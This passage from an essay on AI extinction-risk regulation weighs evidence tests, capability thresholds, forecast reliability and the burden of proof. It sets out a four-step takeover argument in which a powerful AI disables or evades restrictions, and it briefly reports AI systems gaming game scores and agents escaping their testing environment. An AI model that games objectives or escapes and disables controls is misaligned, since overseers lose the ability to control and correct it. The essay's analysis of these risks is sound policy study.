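As under Kaczmarek's rule, the remote pathway would count if it required three independent equipment failures but not if it required unknown physics. The company could calculate the probability of such failures, so HSE would use an ordinary risk assessment. A factor of 10 would then excuse the company from measure 4, but an infinite factor would not. Requiring a causal pathway reduces the number of claims the company must consider but does not limit what the company must spend on the claims that remain.

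When a hazard passes the test but nobody can estimate its probability, HSE constructs credible scenarios and makes assumptions about what would happen. For example, it may assume that a suspected carcinogen does cause cancer, and control it strictly. The scenarios range from the most likely worst case to the worst case possible, depending on the uncertainty. For AI, the worst case possible is extinction. A regulator that assumed extinction would happen would require almost any safeguard, so the choice of scenario could matter as much as the disproportion factor.

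### Capability thresholds as evidence tests

Developers of advanced AI already use something like an evidence test. A capability threshold might, for instance, require a developer to add safeguards once its system can give useful help to someone making a biological weapon. The developer then tests the system for that ability. The mugger cannot change the result by claiming that 10³⁰ lives are at stake rather than a million.

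However, a capability is only one step towards a disaster. Suppose the company's recognised pathway requires a dangerous capability, the theft of the model weights and the failure of society's defences. If each has a 1 in 10 chance given the steps before it, the pathway has the 1 in 1,000 chance in the example. If tests show that the system has the capability, that probability rises to 1 in 100. If the effects of the safeguards rise in proportion, the cost-benefit ratio of measure 2 falls from 5 to 0.5, and that of measure 3 falls from 100 to 10, which just makes it compulsory at a factor of 10. The company must then spend £32bn more because of the test result, but this conclusion also depends on the estimates for the other two steps.

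According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, developers often leave out those other steps. Their thresholds mainly capture the possibility of harm and tend to neglect outside factors, such as who might want to misuse the system. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that this can make thresholds too strict, because criminals may have no access to the system or society may have improved its defences. They recommend that developers first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level and set the thresholds there.

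Thresholds can also be too lenient. A system that fails a capability test may still have the ability if the testers did not find the right way to bring it out, or may gain it when developers improve the system later. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI therefore requires a safety margin, but *Open Problems* reports that developers often omit one. Many developers also measure the extra risk from a new system against a baseline such as their own previous model or a competitor's. If every developer does this, each increase may look small while the total risk keeps rising.

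A capability threshold is therefore a reasonable test for one step in a pathway that somebody has already identified. It gives no protection against a pathway nobody has written a test for, and it does not indicate how much a safeguard is worth. When a system crosses a threshold, some developers refuse to release it and others add safeguards set in advance, so two companies with the same evidence may act quite differently.

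### Probabilities too unreliable for policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would keep estimates of AI extinction risk out of policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents, but there are no past extinctions caused by AI. The second is to calculate it from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do with asteroid impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, but there is no record of successful forecasts of similar events to show whose judgement to trust.

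A good record at ordinary forecasting doesn't show that someone's estimates of rare dangers are accurate. A common scoring method squares the difference between the forecast and the result, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance loses only 0.0001 points, and one who gave it a one in a million chance loses almost nothing. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare dangers ten-thousandfold and still have an excellent score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should avoid restrictive policies that depend on such estimates and prefer policies that would be useful across a wide range of views about the risk.

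An obvious reply is that the company has to decide about measure 1 with or without a reliable probability. If it refuses to spend £40m, it acts as though the benefit were too small to justify the cost. Unreliable estimates are also no reason to assume that the risk is low.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a government needs a better justification than a private investor, because it forces other people to comply. But safety regulators sometimes have to rely on expert judgement. HSE does so when nobody can test competing models of a danger, and says that confidence in the result depends on how it selects the experts and manages their biases. By that standard, a survey that only about one researcher in ten answered is weak support for a costly rule.

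Their preference for policies that make sense under many different estimates is easier to accept, and the gross disproportion test can accommodate it. With a factor of 10, measure 1 remains compulsory even if its true Δp is only a fortieth of the company's estimate. Measure 2 remains compulsory only if its true Δp is at least half the estimate. A regulator that distrusted all the estimates could therefore require measure 1 with some confidence, but ask for better evidence before requiring measure 2. Koessler and colleagues similarly want estimates of AI risk to inform decisions without determining them.

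### A danger that nobody can observe first

Extinction poses a serious problem for any evidence test, because nobody could observe the event and then write the rule. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson argue in *Extinction Risks from AI* that indirect evidence may also be hard to obtain, though they take no position on whether the danger is real.

Their hypothesis extends Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In its extinction-level version, almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. The argument for this has four steps:

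1. People cannot specify their values perfectly, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in physical terms.
2. An AI with a badly specified goal has a reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource.
3. Extreme disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and environment.
4. Restrictions would not stop a sufficiently powerful AI, which could act through people, build other machines, disable the restrictions or do something nobody had foreseen.

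Kovarik and colleagues consider what a model would need to contain before anyone could use it to evaluate the argument, without trying to settle whether these steps are true. They compare this to checking a claim that a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. A model with a stationary Moon can't be used to test that claim, however accurate it is otherwise.

A model of the AI argument must let the AI take apart almost anything in its surroundings, include outcomes that represent extinction, and give the AI at least one of the ways around restrictions in the fourth step. It cannot give the AI one button marked "help" and another marked "harm", because that assumes away the difficulty of defining human values. A boat-racing game fails because a crash can represent at most the death of one captain. A perfect simulation of the real world would contain everything necessary, but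 nobody could work out the AI's best strategy in it and prove that it was the best.

Each requirement complicates a model, so a model that meets them all may be too complicated to solve. The alternative is to experiment with increasingly powerful AI, which raises the risk if the risk is real. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that extinction from AI might be "invisible" to present scientific methods, whether or not the danger is real.

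The UK Health and Safety Executive does not treat an absence of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk, although it accepts that a long and thorough search that finds nothing may be informative. How informative it is depends on how likely the search was to detect the danger if it existed. Suppose a regulator gives a danger a probability of 1 in 1,000, and a test would detect it 90% of the time and never give a false alarm. A negative result lowers the probability to about 1 in 10,000. If the test would detect the danger only 1% of the time, a negative result lowers the probability only to about 1 in 1,010.

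This objection is strong against a rule that requires observed harm or a proven model, but weaker against HSE's rule, which accepts a sound theoretical explanation. The four-step argument might qualify as one. Kovarik and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers might split the problem into parts and study each with a simpler model. AI systems have already found ways to score well in games without doing what their designers intended, and OpenAI's agents escaped from their testing environment in 2026. These cases support parts of the first and fourth steps, but not the assumption that an AI could pursue a goal with unlimited power.

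A regulator still cannot exempt a claim from the evidence test just because its subject is undetectable. Pascal's mugger could also say that no present method can detect his magic powers, and the regulator would then have to exempt his claim too.

### Who has to prove what

An evidence test also moves the burden of proof, which fell on the mine owner in *Edwards*, and this matters most when neither side has the evidence to meet it.

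| Rule | Who must show what | Result if nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| Gross disproportion test with a finite factor | The company must show that the cost is grossly disproportionate | The company adopts the measure |
| Unlimited factor | The company must show that the measure would not lower the risk at all | The company adopts the measure at any price |
| Leverage penalty | The claimant must provide stronger evidence for a larger claim | The company may refuse |
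| Karnofsky's adjustment | The claimant must provide a reliable estimate | The company may refuse |
| HSE's requirement of a good reason | The claimant must provide evidence or a plausible causal explanation | The company may ignore the claim |
| Capability threshold | The company must test its own system | Without a safety margin, the company may proceed |

Some supporters of precaution would put the whole burden of proof on the company. In 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists agreed on the Wingspread statement, which says that the proponent of an activity should bear this burden. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the proponent need not prove with certainty that the activity is safe, since regulators can set a lower standard. But if present methods cannot detect a danger, the company may be unable to meet even a low standard, and it would then have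 to stop.

An outside claimant who bears the whole burden of proof may be unable to get the necessary evidence, because the company controls its systems and knows most about them. A company that may proceed until somebody proves its system is dangerous also has a reason not to investigate the risks.

The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri proposes sharing the burden between an activity's opponents, who would provide some evidence that it might cause serious or irreversible harm, and its proponents, who would have to provide information about it before getting approval. For measure 4, an advocate might explain how three equipment failures could combine to cause extinction, and the company would then have to report how often each kind of equipment fails. If the failure rates confirmed the figure of 1 in 100,000 for each, and the failures were independent, the company could refuse to spend the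 £1bn under a factor of 10. If one fault could cause all three failures at once, the probability could be as high as 1 in 100,000, and the company would have to adopt the measure even with a factor of 1.
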